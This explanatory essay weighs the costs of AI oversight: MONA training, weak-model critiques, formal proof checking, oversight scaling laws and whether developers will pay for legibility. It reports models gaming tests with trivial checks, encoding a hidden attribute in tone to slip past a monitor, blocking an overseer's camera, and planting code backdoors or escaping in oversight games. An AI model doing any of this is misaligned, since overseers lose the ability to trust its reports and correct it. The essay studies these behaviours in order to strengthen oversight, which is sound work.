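In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives correct tests a score of 0.9, whether they are thorough or trivial. The agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the overseer's score, so thorough tests lead to a total reward of 1.5 and trivial ones to 1.9, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests is only the overseer's score, which is 0.9 for both kinds. If the overseer scores thorough tests even slightly higher, the agent learns to write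 those.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very simple tests, such as sets in which every answer was the same, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward, but the resulting programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The model started from a prompt telling it to write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these tasks to improve much.

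In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the constructed dataset, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect the difference. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't change its decisions.

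Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy also responded to tone. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good and ignore how it turns out. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the expected answers.

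### What MONA gives up

MONA deliberately limits a policy to plans that make sense to its overseer. How tight that limit is depends on what the overseer has to predict. If overseers judge whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, they will approve only of plans they could carry out, which comes close to capping the agent's strategy at their own level. They can approve of plans they could never have produced if they instead judge how useful the step will be to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second version to be the right choice in many cases. The agent can also carry out each step with far more skill than the overseer has.

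The MONA paper illustrates what the method loses with move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

The experiments don't measure this loss, because none of them included a good strategy that the overseer couldn't foresee. The closest test is a small grid game in which the researchers added noise to the approval. The agent with no foresight of its own then performed the task less consistently. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and within some range of planning lengths it still didn't cheat. When it could plan further ahead, it learned to block the camera watching it and score twice.

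### Paying with computation instead

A developer could also maintain task performance and use more computing power to make oversight easier, by replacing a strong model that writes little with a weaker one that reasons at length. The weaker model needs more written steps to reach the same answer, so a monitor can read more of its reasoning. If it needs three times the computation to match the stronger model's accuracy, the tax in Leike's sense is 200%. This works only on tasks that the weaker model can do.

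However, more text isn't necessarily more informative. In Anwar and colleagues' programming test, a model that had only learned to reason longer still hid almost all of its cheating. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. One that developers could check is that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning does better than one that sees only its actions. If that advantage shrinks, the developer is paying to generate text that helps the monitor less.

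### Asking a weak model for criticism

A weak overseer that can't judge a whole solution might still notice a missing condition or an unchecked special case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The strong model therefore judged the weak model's criticism, which reverses the roles in debate training, where a strong critic tries to persuade a weak judge.

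Jin and colleagues used science questions from GPQA Diamond, 60 AIME problems and IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements. They also tested critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any.

| Test | Strong model alone | With a weak critic | With a harmful critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, any of 16 attempts | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
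| IFEval, one attempt | 61.6% | 72.1% | 68.3% |
| IFEval, any of 16 attempts | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| AIME, one attempt | 71.7% | 75.0% | not tested |

On the AIME problems, the critic could solve only 40% by itself, yet its critiques helped the strong model, so a critic doesn't need to match the model it criticises. But the gain was two problems out of 60. On IFEval, even harmful critiques produced most of the improvement, which suggests that much of it came from having a second try. The study lacks the obvious control, in which the strong model revises its answer without any critique. The science questions are better evidence that the content of a critique matters, since harmful critiques erased the gain measured on the best of 16 attempts. But a developer can use the best attempt only if they can tell which one is right.

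Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to write, without seeing a critique, what it would have written with one. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% by the sixth pass through the training data, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

The training kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so this method doesn't yet show how to supervise a task that nobody can check. The strong model also decides which criticism to act on. That is fine if it is trying to get the answer right and overlooked something, but a model that had learned to mislead its overseer could ignore the critic.

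### Letting a program do the checking

In mathematics, a checker with no mathematical ability can now oversee work beyond any human expert. Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so b in the acceptance-rate formula is practically zero however strange the strategy, and a policy can't gain reward by sounding convincing. A strategy like move 37 is then welcome, because it is rewarded only if the proof is correct.

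Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing such proofs. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026, Meta released formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

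Some results are therefore now verified before people understand them. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 new results, about a third of them with formal proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help because it cited results without explaining them and scattered key claims across the text. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two properties of one component, it pieced them together from across the paper. This was an informal version of using one model to solve a problem and another to explain the solution.

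### What formal checking leaves out

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Suppose a person formalises "the sum of the first n positive integers" and by mistake lets the sum stop at n−1. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the total is n(n−1)/2, even though this is not the sum the person meant. A reader can catch the mistake by checking one short definition, which is far easier than reading millions of lines of proof, but the reader has to know what the definition should be.

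Nobody can write that short definition for most of what people want from AI, such as a kind condolence letter or a wise medical recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the rules of chess define winning exactly, while dialogue and general computer use are too complex for anyone to specify a reward that fully matches what people intend. Software falls in between, because a developer can prove that a sorting program sorts but not that customers will find an app easy to use.

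Even in mathematics, people want more than correctness. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. AI lets people publish arguments without doing any of these. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October summit of 32 mathematicians, takes a similar position. It recommends that formal proof should supplement existing practice and that experts should guide the libraries of formal results.

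STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned this norm into rules. Its organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For 2027, they limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public, with authors' names attached. The call for papers allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which one of them explains the work. Under STOC's instructions, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

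The videos test whether a person understands the proof, which Lean can't do. They also impose a legibility tax, since a correct theorem can fail this test if nobody can explain it. The rules didn't prevent a surge in submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

### How does oversight scale with the gap?

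Where no formal check exists, a developer would like to know how large a gap in ability oversight can survive. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating for its role, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

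In a game between an overseer and an opponent, a model's rating in either role depends on its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score. Below some level of ability, the model can't play and its rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the two roles. Progress in AI helps oversight if the overseer's slope is steeper and hurts it if the opponent's is steeper.

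Oversight can also be done in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally able opponent. If the opponent is 400 points more able, the advantage cancels out and direct oversight succeeds half the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, the total falls to 56%. If the gap is 800 points, even the best plan, with four stages, succeeds only a third of the time. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, adding stages lowers the chance of success.

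Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games and estimated the chance of success for a gap of 400 Elo points with the best number of stages. At that gap, the Elo formula implies that users would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
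| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The numbers for the other games are low, but they are extrapolated from simple games. The calculation assumes that the straight lines continue and that failures at different stages are independent. It also uses Chatbot Arena scores to measure general ability, though they partly reflect what users like.

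The slopes may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents barely improved on weaker ones. This fits Wang's tentative finding that a judge's own quality matters more than the gap. In the backdoor game, stronger opponents won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Those that worked were no harder to spot than weaker models' working backdoors.

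However, the opponents were prompted rather than trained against the overseer. Kenton and colleagues' policy needed training to find its judge's weaknesses, so testing against a fixed opponent may make oversight look easier than it is. Even if each round of oversight has only a 1% chance of failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 rounds.

### Will anyone pay the tax?

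Leike's argument from competition suggests that developers won't sacrifice much for any of this. The argument applies especially to oversight, because buyers can easily compare models' scores but can't easily see how well a developer could oversee a model. Developers may therefore refuse to make the sacrifice even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

The usual reply is that an answer nobody can check is worth less, but whether this justifies using a less accurate model depends on how much harm mistakes do. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, the illegible model was about 80% accurate and the legible one about 60%. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, and acting on a wrong one subtracts c. A user who trusts every illegible answer gains 0.8 − 0.2c on average, while a user who can spot and discard every wrong legible answer gains 0.6. The legible model is then better if c is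 above 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. If the user accepts only 90% of the right legible answers and still accepts 20% of the wrong ones, c has to be above about 2.2. On these assumptions, a hospital might accept a 20-point drop in accuracy for legibility, but someone who wants ideas for a birthday party would not.

Formal checking weakens the reply. If a program discards the wrong answers, the illegible model is worth 0.8 and the user has no reason to give anything up for legibility, at least as a safeguard against mistakes. OpenAI's October release fits this pattern, since the company published its results first, many with Lean proofs, and promised better exposition in future. But *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also says that OpenAI will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, so the company evidently sees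 some value in proofs that people can follow. OpenAI accepted much of the advisory group's advice on how to release results, but it called continued testing important and did not accept the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

Customers' demand for readable answers also doesn't extend to readable reasoning. A developer could split the work between a solver and a translator, and sell clear explanations even as the solver's reasoning became impossible to follow. Customers would have little reason to object, because monitoring that reasoning mainly guards against rare misconduct that may harm other people instead. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep their graders from reading chains of thought, but they do so because of their own safety concerns, and buyers can't easily verify it.

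Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, advise against training today's systems with MONA, because current models can do only limited harm and better monitoring is a cheaper first step. They think the method may become necessary once models are so capable that developers must assume some reward hacks will go undetected. By then, though, strategies that no overseer would have foreseen may also be worth far more money, so forgoing them by using MONA could cost developers the most when they most need the method.
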